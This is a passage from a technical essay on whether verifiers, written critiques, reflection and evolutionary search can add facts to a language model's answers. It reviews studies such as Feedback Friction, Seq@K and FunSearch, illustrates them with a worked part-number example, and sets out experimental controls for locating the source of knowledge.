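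| Where the line goes | Chance that the output matches the line | Tokens the generator writes |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's prompt | nearly 100% | 4 |
| Outcome verifier, 16 answers | 0.16% | 64 |
| Outcome verifier, 46,000 answers | 99% | 184,000 |
| Process verifier, digit by digit | 100% | about 40 |

The prompt is the cheapest route by far, because the generator reads the number instead of having to guess it. Miao and colleagues measure what a passage contributes in this way. With $a$ for the right answer, $L$ for its length in tokens, $x$ for the question and $d$ for the passage, the gain is

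$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log \frac{p(a_l \mid x, d, a_{<l})}{p(a_l \mid x, a_{<l})}$$

For the valve, the measure is about 3.3 bits per digit. It is negative when a passage makes the right answer less likely, which may have happened with GPT-4o on 2WikiMultihopQA. Miao and colleagues use the measure as a reward in training. It can't score answers to new questions, because computing it requires the right answer.

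In real systems, the difference in compute is also large. Med-PRM processes up to 4,096 tokens to score one solution, so scoring 64 can take about 262,000 tokens unless the system saves and reuses its computation on the documents. Putting the passages in a prompt would mean processing their 3,072 tokens once. KCTS runs both the generator and the classifier 50 times for every token it outputs, or 1,600 times each for a 32-token reply.

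A passage in the prompt can distract the generator or override an otherwise correct answer, and the generator may also ignore it, as Flan-T5 often did. A passage given to the verifier instead can't cause these problems, but it helps only if the generator proposes something the passage supports.

### When to keep the passage with the verifier

Despite the cost, there are reasons to show a passage only to the verifier, or to give it to both.

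One is privacy, since a hospital might want to use an outside company's model without sending it patient records. A verifier inside the hospital could read the records and return only verdicts, but the verdicts would still reveal information about the records. Anyone who could freely query a process verifier that checks single digits could learn the valve's number within 40 checks. If the hospital instead picked one of 16 finished answers and revealed only its choice, it would disclose at most four bits per question, but the records could then add at most four bits to the answer. Limiting what the verdicts disclose therefore also limits what the records can contribute. Med-PRM and RAG-Star used published texts, so they provide no evidence about how well such an arrangement would work.

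A second use of verifiers is to check whether the output is faithful to its source. A generator that has read a contract can still misquote it, and a separate check against the contract may catch the error. The verifier doesn't need any knowledge the generator lacks, but it has to read the contract more carefully. The KCTS results support this use, at least for generators that are weak at reading documents. On 50 news summaries, human raters gave KCTS an average groundedness score of 2.97 out of 3, compared with 2.60 for Flan-T5 alone and 2.93 for ChatGPT.

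A third reason, which follows from the table, is protection against misleading passages. Suppose a misprint in the register gives the number as 4828. If the line is in the prompt, the generator will copy the misprint. With best-of-16, the output will almost never be 4828, because the generator almost never proposes it. The same limit keeps out correct information that the generator lacks. A process verifier doesn't protect against the misprint, because it would steer the generator to it one digit at a time.

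Best-of-N also does not protect against errors that the generator already tends to make. If the generator answers Sydney a quarter of the time when asked for Australia's capital, at least one of 16 samples will be Sydney 99 per cent of the time, and a verifier given a misleading passage would pick it. The protection is strongest on subjects where the generator is already reliable, and documents are least needed there.

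### A name the generator never proposes

The hardest case for a verifier that only scores answers is a document that names something the generator never suggests. Suppose a biography identifies the French painter who married the obscure novelist, but his name doesn't appear in any of 1,000 samples. A system whose outcome verifier has the biography can report that it has no supported answer, but it can't give the right one. That is still better than giving a wrong name. If the verifier searches for the generator's wrong guesses, it may not even find the right page.

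A process verifier has a better chance if the name's improbability is spread over several tokens. But KCTS keeps only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, so it can't produce a name whose first token ranks lower. With GPT-3.5, Choi and colleagues could reweight only the five most probable tokens. Doing so raised a measure of shared words between response and passage from 25.8 to 26.9 per cent. They then let a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, propose tokens, had the classifier rank them, and added the result to GPT-3.5's own scores. This second method reached 27.4 per cent, and combining the two reached 27.9. These gains are small and come from 100 examples, and GPT-3.5 already had the passage in its prompt.

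These experiments leave largely untested the hardest case, where the generator never proposes the right answer. In the KCTS tests the generator could read the name in its prompt, and most of Med-PRM's questions list the right answer among the options. The open-ended diagnoses come closer to testing this case, but Yun and colleagues don't report how often the right disease was missing from all 64 solutions. Jiang and colleagues found that exploring the tree further eventually stopped improving RAG-Star's results. They attribute this to the limits of the generator's knowledge, but they measured it on yes-or-no questions, where the generator can always propose the right answer.

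The obvious remedy is to extract the name of every person in the biography and add it to the generator's list of candidates, much as El Hamdani and colleagues restricted answers to names from a knowledge base. If the biography names 16 people, the verifier needs only four bits to pick out the husband, even if the generator would never have thought of him. But the document then supplies part of the answer before the verifier has scored anything. The verifier could also write the name in a comment for the generator to copy.

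## Written feedback and repeated revision

A written comment enters the generator's prompt, so it can supply an answer that the generator would never propose on its own. It can also carry more information than a choice among finished answers. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey up to 16.6 bits, which is more than the part number requires.

Capacity therefore seldom limits a critic, meaning a verifier that writes comments. The result depends on what information the critic has, how much of it the comment contains, and whether the generator uses it.

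### From "wrong" to the whole answer

Suppose the generator answers that the valve's part number is 4912, when the right number is 4827. The comment "wrong" rules out one of the 10,000 four-digit candidates. "The second digit is 8" leaves 1,000, and "the number is 4827" leaves one. The table compares four kinds of comment for a generator that uses every comment and otherwise guesses at random.

| Comment after each wrong answer | Candidates left after 4912 | Average attempts needed | Growth with L steps and S options |
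|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 9,999 | about 5,000 | S^L |
| Place of the first wrong digit | 900 | 19 | S × L |
| Place of the first wrong digit and its correction | 100 | 4.6 | L |
| The whole number | 1 | 2 | constant |

A generator that couldn't read the earlier verdicts would need 10,000 attempts on average. Using those verdicts to avoid repeating failed attempts only halves that number, and feedback that locates the first mistake reduces it far more.

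The last column follows Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), who in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* analyze how hard it is to learn a hidden solution with L steps and S options per step. They measure this difficulty by the longest possible series of attempts in which the comments on earlier attempts never determine how good the next one will be. They also prove that comments can't make learning harder than a score would if they distinguish good attempts from bad ones at least as well as the score does.

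The proof assumes that the learner interprets the comments correctly and rules out every possibility that conflicts with them. Real models don't do this automatically. In Battleship and Minesweeper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally did worse when it chose each move directly from the history of comments than when a program had it write several hypotheses consistent with the comments and compare moves under each.

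### Where checking ends and telling begins

When a critic writes "the number is 4827", a sceptic can fairly object that the critic has answered the question and the generator has only copied the answer. Whether this still counts as verification depends on how one defines verification, and two definitions are reasonable.

One way to separate checking from telling is by the content of the comment. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey, distinguishes evaluative feedback, which rates an action, from imperative feedback, which gives a preferred one. By this distinction, "the second digit is wrong" is checking and "the second digit is 8" is telling. A system that depends on telling shows only that the generator can read information it is given, and putting the register in its prompt would be a simpler way to show that.

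The other answer is that checking and telling differ only in degree, since a process verifier that only accepts or rejects single digits also eventually reveals the whole number.

The second answer seems right when the question is whether a verifier's facts can reach the output, since the information test gives the same result for both. The distinction still matters in practice, because a critic must have an answer to state it, while a program can check proposed factors of a number without having the right ones.

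Researchers who study revision usually remove the answer from the critic's comments so that the critic doesn't simply supply it. This safeguard is narrow, because a filter that deletes "4827" would let through "three times 1609", which equals the same number.

### A critic that has the correct answer

In June 2025, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested how well models revise when the critic has the correct answer. Each question went through the following loop:

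1. The solver, which is the generator in this experiment, answers the question.
2. If the answer is right, the loop stops.
3. If it is wrong, a feedback model receives the question, all earlier answers and comments, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. It then writes a comment.
4. A filter replaces the correct answer with "[masked]" wherever it appears in the comment.
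5. The solver receives the question again, with all its earlier answers and the comments on them, and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

The researchers compared three levels of feedback. At the simplest level, the solver was told only that its answer was wrong. At the next level, the solver saw the correct answer and wrote a comment for its own later use. At the highest level, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comment from the same information.

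The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since surpassed all of them. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, science, trivia, general knowledge and long multiplication.

Llama 4 Maverick scored higher with comments from GPT-4.1 mini than with bare notices. Its score rose by 26.7 percentage points to 73.3 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and by 10.6 points to 96.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The AIME gain amounts to eight of the competition's 30 problems.

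But every solver stopped short of its ceiling, the accuracy it would have reached if it had used all the correct feedback. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below their ceilings on AIME and 3 to 8 per cent below on GPQA. When solvers had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16 instead of base 10, none exceeded 20 per cent accuracy after ten rounds, although both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

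#### How much the comments conveyed

The GPQA result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a solver can use repeated attempts at a multiple-choice question to eliminate options. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected one would always be right by its fourth attempt. Even ten independent random guesses would include the right option 94 per cent of the time. Maverick's 96.5 per cent is barely above that, and its 85.9 per cent with bare notices is well below it. The models were evidently not eliminating options. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that the models often kept choosing the same one or two options despite repeated rejections.

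AIME is better evidence because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so ten guesses seldom include the right one. However, the comments could contain the steps of the worked solution with only the final answer masked. AIME answers can also be worked out from the question, so the gain could come from computation that the critic supplied or prompted, rather than from facts the model lacked.

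For the two sets of trivia questions, masking the answer removes the information a solver needs if it doesn't know the fact. A comment can still hint at the answer, but the hint works only if the solver's weights already connect it to the right name. A solver that still fails may therefore do so because it lacks the fact, not because it fails to use the comment.

This affects how to read the researchers' main explanation, which is that solvers fail to follow good feedback. They had o4-mini sort the two Claude solvers' remaining errors by cause. It attributed 63 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the task, to this failure, and human annotators agreed with its labels 96 per cent of the time. Yet in one published example of such a failure, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat, then gave the same answer after feedback advised it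 to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first. That feedback in effect conveyed only that wheat was wrong.

#### Explanations and remedies

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the plateaus and found little support for any of them. Solvers that gave their first answers higher probabilities were not harder to correct. How often people looked up a question's subject on Wikipedia made no consistent difference, and neither did the number of reasoning steps a problem required. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so unusually hard questions alone don't explain the plateaus.

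Most of the solvers ran at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), which makes repetition more likely. Raising the temperature each round barely helped, because the answers became more varied without converging on the right one. Drawing 25 answers, discarding those the solver had already given, and picking one of the rest at random worked better. This raised accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but not to the ceiling.

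### Newer models and more exact comments

Repeating the experiment on current models would show whether these plateaus persist. The closest evidence comes from two studies published in autumn 2026, which used different tasks.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a program to write the comments, so their quality was not in doubt. The 19 models had to write text with an exact number of words, with certain words in certain places, or with a set number of sentences and no forbidden words. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete. Each model could revise up to eight times.

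Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The strongest current models can therefore follow exact revision instructions almost perfectly, at least on tasks like these. The tasks concern only the form of a text, but a model that does this well would very likely also copy a part number from a comment correctly.

Weaker models differed in ways that size doesn't explain. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 75.8 per cent, while the larger Qwen3 32B averaged 56.0. When Llama and three other small models revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama finished 42 to 77 points ahead of the others. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged, whether the program's feedback was to remove ten words or add twenty.

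In 85 per cent of failed runs on the word-count task, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier drafts and comments from the prompt made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to write something new, but raised its final success rate on these stuck cases by only 10.8 percentage points, to 21.7 per cent.

#### A critic with and without the grading criteria

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a comment conveys something the generator lacks. It compares critics that had the grading rubric with critics that didn't, on tasks that require reasoning with specialist knowledge. The table gives the share of requirements missed in the first answer that the model met in its best later answer. It pools results from five models with 30 tasks each.

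| What the model receives before the next attempt | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so it starts afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice of failure | 34.4% |
| A comment from a critic without the rubric | 36.8% |
| A comment from a critic with the rubric | 73.8% |

Fluent criticism was no better than trying again. Comments helped only when the critic had information about the grading, in which case they doubled the share of repairs. This is good evidence that comments can carry information from a critic to the output.

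However, some of the information in a rubric is about what the grader wants rather than about the world. In one task, the model had to act as a strength-training coach for women and refuse a request from a user on a men's team. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused, but the rubric also required it to cite the user's gender as the reason. A model can't infer such a requirement with certainty from general knowledge, so the requirement resembles an arbitrary fact, but supplying it doesn't show that the critic corrected a false belief.

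Some models still failed after they received good comments. Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label 842 revisions across four sets of tasks. About 22 per cent satisfied none of the requests in the comments, 34 per cent satisfied some and 44 per cent satisfied all. Many that satisfied all of them still failed because the model broke a requirement its earlier answer had met. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) reports the same kind of error, along with revisions that repeat the original mistake and revisions that fix it but introduce new errors later in the reasoning.

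Comments from users can also contain information that a model doesn't have. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model improve flawed responses with and without such comments. On naturalistic data, the large model fixed the problem in 89 per cent of cases with the comment and 70 per cent without it. For the small model, the figures were 53 and 26 per cent. Because the large model fixed most of the problems without comments, comparing its revisions only with the original responses would greatly overstate how much the comments helped.

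### Critics that look facts up

A deployed system has no answer key or rubric, so its critic needs another source of information. Two early systems used search and other tools to get it. RARR, from 2022, writes questions about the claims in a finished text, searches the web for evidence, and edits the claims that the evidence contradicts. CRITIC, from 2023, has the generator use tools such as a search engine, write a critique based on the results, and revise its answer.

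Both systems can add facts that the generator lacks, because the revision step can use text from the search. A document-based score can help only if the generator proposes the right answer itself.

The critic and the generator can be the same model. By the information test, the facts then come from the search results, not the criticism. A fair experiment would put those results directly into the generator's prompt and check whether writing a critique adds anything. The critique may still help choose what to search for, since a wrong claim shows which fact needs checking.

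When a critic's search finds nothing relevant, the critic has only general knowledge to draw on. The rubric experiment suggests that revising from its comments may then work no better than making a fresh attempt.

### Revision without outside information

A generator that criticises its own answer without search, an answer key or an outside verdict can at best recover a fact it knows or correct a slip in reasoning, and it often fails to do even that. *RefineBench* (2025) gave models 1,000 problems from 11 fields and let them revise their answers for up to five turns. Most gained little when they had to find the faults themselves, but improved markedly when they received feedback. Reasoning models tended to keep fixing the same aspects of an answer and miss the others.

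A gain that seems to come from revision can come from the extra attempts instead. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the two effects with a design like a placebo-controlled drug trial. Small models wrote short Python programs, and a program tested each one. After a failure, the model tried again up to eight times with one of four prompts. The table shows the share of 378 tasks that each of three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder solved.

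| What the new prompt adds to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the fault first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program. Test output showing the failing input, the expected result and the actual result made no measurable difference compared with the bare notice. The test output appears to have raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but it lowered the score by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts.

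Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, where a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits instead of trying a new approach. Between 33 and 68 per cent of retries were almost identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2 to 14 per cent when it couldn't. Adding solved examples of other tasks to the prompt did no measurable harm, so prompt length doesn't explain the loss. Two DeepSeek models showed the same pattern, and across both families the loss was larger for models whose first attempts were worse.

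The finding is limited to small models and short programs, and stronger models can behave differently. Yen and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its attempt had failed raised its success on coding tasks 17 to 26 points above that of independent attempts. The same message changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, the average gain across six models was only 1 point. A capable model can often find the mistake in a program once it knows there is one, but it can't work out a missing requirement this way.

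The effect of feedback is hard to judge without a control for extra attempts. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gave four models error messages and failed tests on 32 difficult programming problems, and all four improved substantially. But it compared these results with a single attempt, so some of the improvement would probably have occurred with extra attempts alone.

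### When reflection beats a fresh start

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, offer a theory of when learning from failures beats independent sampling. A solution has up to $n$ steps with up to $W$ options at each. After every failed attempt, a reflection marks one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to take that step again from the same point. If $s_0(a \mid h)$ is the model's original score for step $a$ after prefix $h$, and $k(h,a)$ is the number of times a reflection has marked it, the new score is

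$$s(a \mid h) = s_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, k(h,a)$$

Each mark divides the step's odds by $e^{\eta}$, so a larger $\eta$ means a stronger reaction to the feedback.

The benefit depends on whether the reflection finds the earliest mistake. Suppose the generator writes 5193 for the valve. Marking the initial 5 as wrong rules out 1,000 numbers, while marking the final 3 rules out only one. If the reflection marks only later digits, the next attempt is as likely as before to start with a wrong digit. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflections find mistakes only in the second half of a solution until none are left there, the chance of a correct first step can stay the same for the first $2^{n/2}$ attempts. For a solution of 40 steps, that is about a million attempts.

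When reflections find early mistakes often enough, the number of attempts needed is at most about

$$T = \tilde O\!\left(nWm + \frac{nW}{p\,\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{p^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of times the same mistake may have to recur before the reflection can find it, and $p$ is the probability that the reflection then finds it. $\gamma$ is the smallest probability that the generator gives to a correct next step, $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. The bound grows linearly with $n$, while the number of attempts needed by independent sampling can grow exponentially.

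Short delays in flagging a mistake are tolerable, but the harm grows exponentially with the number of steps between the mistake and the flag. In this theory, a reflection that wrongly endorses a bad step always lowers the chance of a correct solution, while the method can still work if a moderate number of good steps are marked as bad.

#### What the theory assumes

The theory requires every correct next step to have a probability above zero, so it concerns finding solutions within the generator's support. The dependence on $\gamma$ is mild, since reducing the probability of a correct step from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles $\log(1/\gamma)$. The dependence on $W$ matters more for facts. A digit has ten options, but the painter's name may be one of thousands of plausible names, and reflections would have to rule out the others one by one.

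The theory also requires that the reflection can find the mistake. If the answer can be derived, the generator may be able to find the mistake itself. In a small test, Qwen3 4B often identified the step that contained a single planted error. In the valve example, only a critic with access to the register could reliably find the mistake.

Evidence from *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms for optimisation problems, fits this account. In 119 cases where a model's first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94, compared with 67 for a fresh attempt. The advantage was mostly that models needed fewer attempts. Across all 972 cases, they solved 963 within three attempts with reflection, but needed ten fresh attempts to match that. Reflection helped most when the feedback named the defect. For most of its failures, GPT-6 Luna received the less specific message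 that the result missed its target, and it solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

Keeping failed attempts in the prompt can anchor a weak model to a bad approach, but those attempts also contain the evidence the model needs for reflection. Yen and colleagues found that replacing earlier attempts with a summary made little difference in coding but lowered success by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

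### Feeding the best attempts back

An evolutionary loop puts its most successful attempts back into the prompt instead of its failures. The generator writes variants of a good attempt, an evaluator scores them, and the best variants become the starting point for the next round. The evaluator doesn't need to write comments, because its scores determine which attempts appear in the prompt.

The part-number example shows why this is powerful. Suppose the evaluator scores each number by how many digits are right and in the right place. The generator copies the best number so far and changes one random digit to another. If $k$ digits are still wrong, a variant improves the number with probability $k/36$. Starting with no correct digits, the loop needs on average

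$$\frac{36}{4} + \frac{36}{3} + \frac{36}{2} + \frac{36}{1} = 75$$

variants to reach 4827, whereas sampling whole numbers takes 10,000 on average. The register still supplies all the information about the digits, but each round preserves what earlier choices have gained. With an evaluator that only accepts 4827 and rejects everything else, the loop has no partial success to build on and loses this advantage.

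The same accumulation can take a generator far beyond what it would write in one attempt. Suppose a good program requires ten successive improvements, and the model finds each with probability one in a hundred. With an evaluator that recognises every improvement, the model can make all ten in about 1,000 attempts. Getting all ten right at once would take about $10^{20}$ attempts. The finished program was always in the generator's support, but its probability was too small for the model to produce it in one attempt in practice.

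FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, applied this method with a frozen language model to open problems in mathematics. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are collections of points in a particular kind of grid with no three on a line. The model wrote programs to build such sets, and the evaluator ran them, discarded invalid results and scored the rest by size. The system then put high-scoring programs into the prompt for the model to improve. In eight dimensions, it found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496. Jiang, Liu and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, also uses an evaluator's scores to refine candidate programs.

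In the cap-set search, the evaluator could count points and check the rule, but neither it nor any publication the model could have memorised contained the larger set. The result was new to everyone, yet the information test gives zero, as it does for any derivable conclusion. The discovery came from repeated selection among programs that the generator proposed and the evaluator ran.

This route works only when someone can write an evaluator that measures partial progress without already having the answer. For cap sets, the evaluator can score each valid set by its size, because a larger one is always better. Guesses at a randomly assigned part number can't be scored this way, because no one can tell whether 4828 is closer than 5193 without consulting the register.

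## How experiments can locate the source of knowledge

When a system answers more questions correctly with a verifier than without one, the verifier may have supplied the missing facts, the generator may have already contained them but rarely produced them, or one of the generator's extra attempts may have been right by chance. Six experimental designs help distinguish these explanations: swapping the models, letting the verifier answer alone, testing on facts that neither model could have learned, giving a document to only one model, adding the right answer to the candidates by hand, and scrambling the verifier's scores.

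### Swapping the generator or the verifier

A researcher can pair several generators with several verifiers, changing only one of the two at a time. If the same generator does better with verifier B than with verifier A, the difference comes from the verifiers. But the design doesn't show what B contributed, because two models differ in reasoning and reading ability as well as in the facts they hold.

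*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested each of 15 models as both generator and verifier on mathematics, college-level knowledge questions and verbal reasoning. The results depended heavily on which models were paired. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17 per cent of those from Qwen3 32B. Weak generators tend to make easily spotted contradictions, while strong ones carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

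A weak generator can gain a lot from a verifier that gives it no facts. On 181 mathematics problems, filtering the solutions with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The gap probably shrank at least partly because the smaller model's errors were easier to catch.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from a verifier as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's own accuracy. The gain was larger in mathematics and logic than on tasks that depend on knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

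Verifiers also helped more when they came from a different model family than the generator. Lu and colleagues attribute this to verifiers accepting more wrong answers the more their own solutions resemble the generator's. The extra help therefore may not come from one family's facts reaching the other's output.

The number of samples can also change the result of a swap. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) kept one verifier and varied the generator from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on AIME competition problems. Best-of-N did slightly worse than a plain majority vote with few samples and far worse with many. A comparison at a single sample size could therefore make the same verifier look harmless or damaging, depending on the size chosen.

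### Small generators with larger verifiers

In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Gan, Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3 1.7B as the generator throughout and built process verifiers from either Qwen3 1.7B or Qwen3 4B. At each step, beam search kept four partial solutions and tried 12 continuations of each. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, for four ways of training the verifier.

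| Training of the verifier | 1.7B verifier | 4B verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for single steps | 55.4% | 61.4% |
| Labels for final answers | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Both, with the model's own guesses as extra step labels | 67.7% | 65.7% |
| Both, with a model of how steps break or repair a solution | 70.0% | 79.8% |

With the last method, which the study proposes, the larger verifier scored 9.8 points higher than the smaller one. The generator and the search were the same, so the gain comes from building the verifier on a larger model. Training mattered even more. The 4-billion-parameter verifiers ranged from 61.4 to 79.8 per cent depending on how they were trained, and with one method the larger verifier did slightly worse than the smaller one.

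These results cannot show that the larger verifier supplied facts. The answers follow from the questions, so by the information test the verifier had no information to add. A larger verifier can do more of the computation, which is enough to explain the gain.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested wider gaps in size in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, using generators of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and process verifiers of 1.5 to 72 billion on mathematics. They report that a generator with 1 billion parameters can outscore one with 405 billion on MATH500. But the small model had a trained verifier and many attempts, while the large one wrote a single solution, so the result doesn't show how much of the small model's success came from the verifier's knowledge.

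The same study found that process verifiers often fail to transfer between generators. With Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, search guided by some verifiers kept improving as the budget grew, while search guided by others did worse than a majority vote. In a case study, one verifier gave high scores to short responses and led the search to wrong answers. So a swap may measure how well a verifier fits a generator's style.

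*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with Llama 3.2 3B as the generator, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters beat one with 8 billion by more than 7 points on 100 mathematics problems. The smaller verifier writes out its reasoning before it judges a step, and it had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Averaging four of its judgements raised accuracy by more than another 5 points. The verifier's weights were unchanged, so that improvement came from additional computation and not from additional facts.

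### The verifier on its own

Researchers can add a simple check to any swap by asking the verifier's model the questions directly. If that model answers about as many correctly as the full system does, the generator may be contributing little beyond the wording.

In experiments by Gan and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B solved 65.8 per cent of the MATH500 problems with one attempt at each, and Qwen3 4B solved 77.4 per cent. The 1.7B model reached 79.8 per cent when guided by a verifier built from the 4B model. That is only 2.4 points above what the 4B model scored alone before it was trained as a verifier, and on 500 problems the difference could be chance. The verifier may mostly have steered the 1.7B model towards solutions that the 4B model could have written itself.

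Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that their verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the generator's solution with their own. When verifiers wrongly rejected correct solutions to hard problems, their own solutions contained a mistake in 39.1 per cent of cases.

Testing a verifier by having it answer questions alone can understate what it holds, since a model may recognise a name that it can't recall. The test is also impossible for a program that only accepts or rejects answers, and it doesn't measure what the generator holds. Suppose a system newly gets 100 questions right and the verifier alone gets 90 of them right. The verifier could have supplied up to 90 facts, but the generator may already have held the same 90 and seldom written them.

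### Facts that no model could have learned

The surest way to know that a generator lacks a fact is to invent the fact after training has ended. The researcher should choose the answer at random, because other invented details can make the answer easier to guess. For example, a model could guess that a company called Nordvik is based in Oslo because the name sounds Norwegian, without having learned anything about the company.

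Real events after the training cutoff are a more natural test but a weaker one, because a model can predict some of them. Developers may also have added newer text during later tuning, as they may have done with GPT-3.5 in the proxy-tuning study of recent news.

Invented facts are all absent from the generator, so experiments that use them can show whether a verifier can inject facts, but not how often it does so on real questions, where the generator holds part of the answer.

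### Giving a document to one model and withholding it from the other

A researcher can run the same generator and verifier four times, with a document in the generator's prompt, in the verifier's input, in both, or in neither. This changes only which model has access to the document, whereas swapping models changes many things at once.

Suppose a researcher invents 500 companies and assigns each a home town at random from a list of 60. One line of text per company records its town. The generator sees the list of towns and writes 16 answers to each question, and the verifier picks one. The figures below are hypothetical.

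| | Verifier without the line | Verifier with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Generator without the line | 2% | 21% |
| Generator with the line | 88% | 90% |

The researcher also finds that when the generator hasn't read the line, the right town is among the 16 candidates in 24 per cent of the pools.

With no document, the system answers 10 of the 500 questions correctly, and blind guessing would give about eight. When only the verifier has the line, the system answers 105 correctly. If the researcher used the same pools of candidates both times, only the line can explain the additional 95 correct answers, so this is injection, although a small amount. Naming one of 60 towns takes 5.9 bits, and an output that is right 21 per cent of the time carries about half a bit if the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other towns.

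Putting the same line in the generator's prompt produces 440 right answers, which corresponds to about 4.7 bits per question. So the document contributes roughly nine times as much information when the generator can read it.

#### What the 24 per cent adds

The verifier can only pick a town that the generator proposed, so no score in the upper row of the table can exceed 24 per cent. The right town was in 120 pools, and the verifier with the line picked it in 105 of them, or 87.5 per cent. This verifier is good, and its overall score is only 21 per cent because few pools contained the right town.

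In 380 of the 395 failures, the generator never proposed the right town, and in the other 15 the verifier missed it. A perfect verifier would therefore add only 3 percentage points. Having the generator write 64 answers instead of 16 would raise the ceiling to about 66 per cent.

Sixteen blind guesses among 60 towns include the right one 24 per cent of the time, so finding it in 24 per cent of the pools isn't a sign that the generator knew something about the companies. If the researcher had found the right town in 40 per cent of the pools, the likely explanation would be a leak, perhaps through the companies' names.

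#### The lower row

When the generator already has the line, giving it to the verifier as well raises the score from 88 to 90 per cent. This 2-point difference is ten questions, and its standard error is also about 2 points if the two runs are treated as separate samples. Comparing the runs question by question is more informative. A net gain of ten would be good evidence of a real improvement if ten wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong, but not if 30 became right and 20 became wrong.

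Even a real gain here would not be knowledge injection, because the generator's prompt already contained the line, just as it contained the passage in the KCTS experiments.

Putting the line in the prompt accounts for 86 of the 88 points between the score with no document (2 per cent) and the score for both models with the document (90 per cent). If a report gave only those two scores, readers could easily credit the verifier with the whole rise.

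Many experiments fill in only part of such a table. For example, Med-PRM gave its documents only to the verifier. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for verifiers that compare solutions with a reference answer, also includes a judging prompt that omits the reference. A test of this kind likewise needs to prompt its verifier both with and without the reference.

Leaving the document out also shortens the verifier's input and removes any hint about the answer's form. A stricter version of the experiment gives the verifier the line about a different company, so only the relevant fact is missing.

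### Adding the right answer by hand

Counting the pools shows how often the generator failed to propose the right answer, but not how the verifier would have judged that answer in the 380 pools that lacked it. To find out, the researcher can replace one wrong candidate in each of those pools with the right town and rerun the verifier, much as Gekhman and colleagues added database answers to their samples in *Inside-Out*.

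If the verifier picks the added town about 87 per cent of the time, the model's failure to propose that town was the only obstacle in nearly all of those cases. If the verifier picks the town only half the time, more samples would help less than the ceiling suggests.

An answer that a researcher types in may stand out from the generator's own answers. To check for this, the researcher can test a verifier without the line, which should pick the added town about once in 16 times. If it picks the town much more often, something about the wording reveals which answer was added.

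Accuracy after such an addition measures only recognition, because the researcher has supplied part of the answer. The system could not reach that accuracy unaided.

### Random and shuffled scores

Another control keeps the whole system running but makes the verifier's judgements meaningless. A short proof in *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) shows what to expect. Choosing with a verifier that accepts or rejects beats taking a single sample if and only if

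$$\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{wrong}) > 1$$

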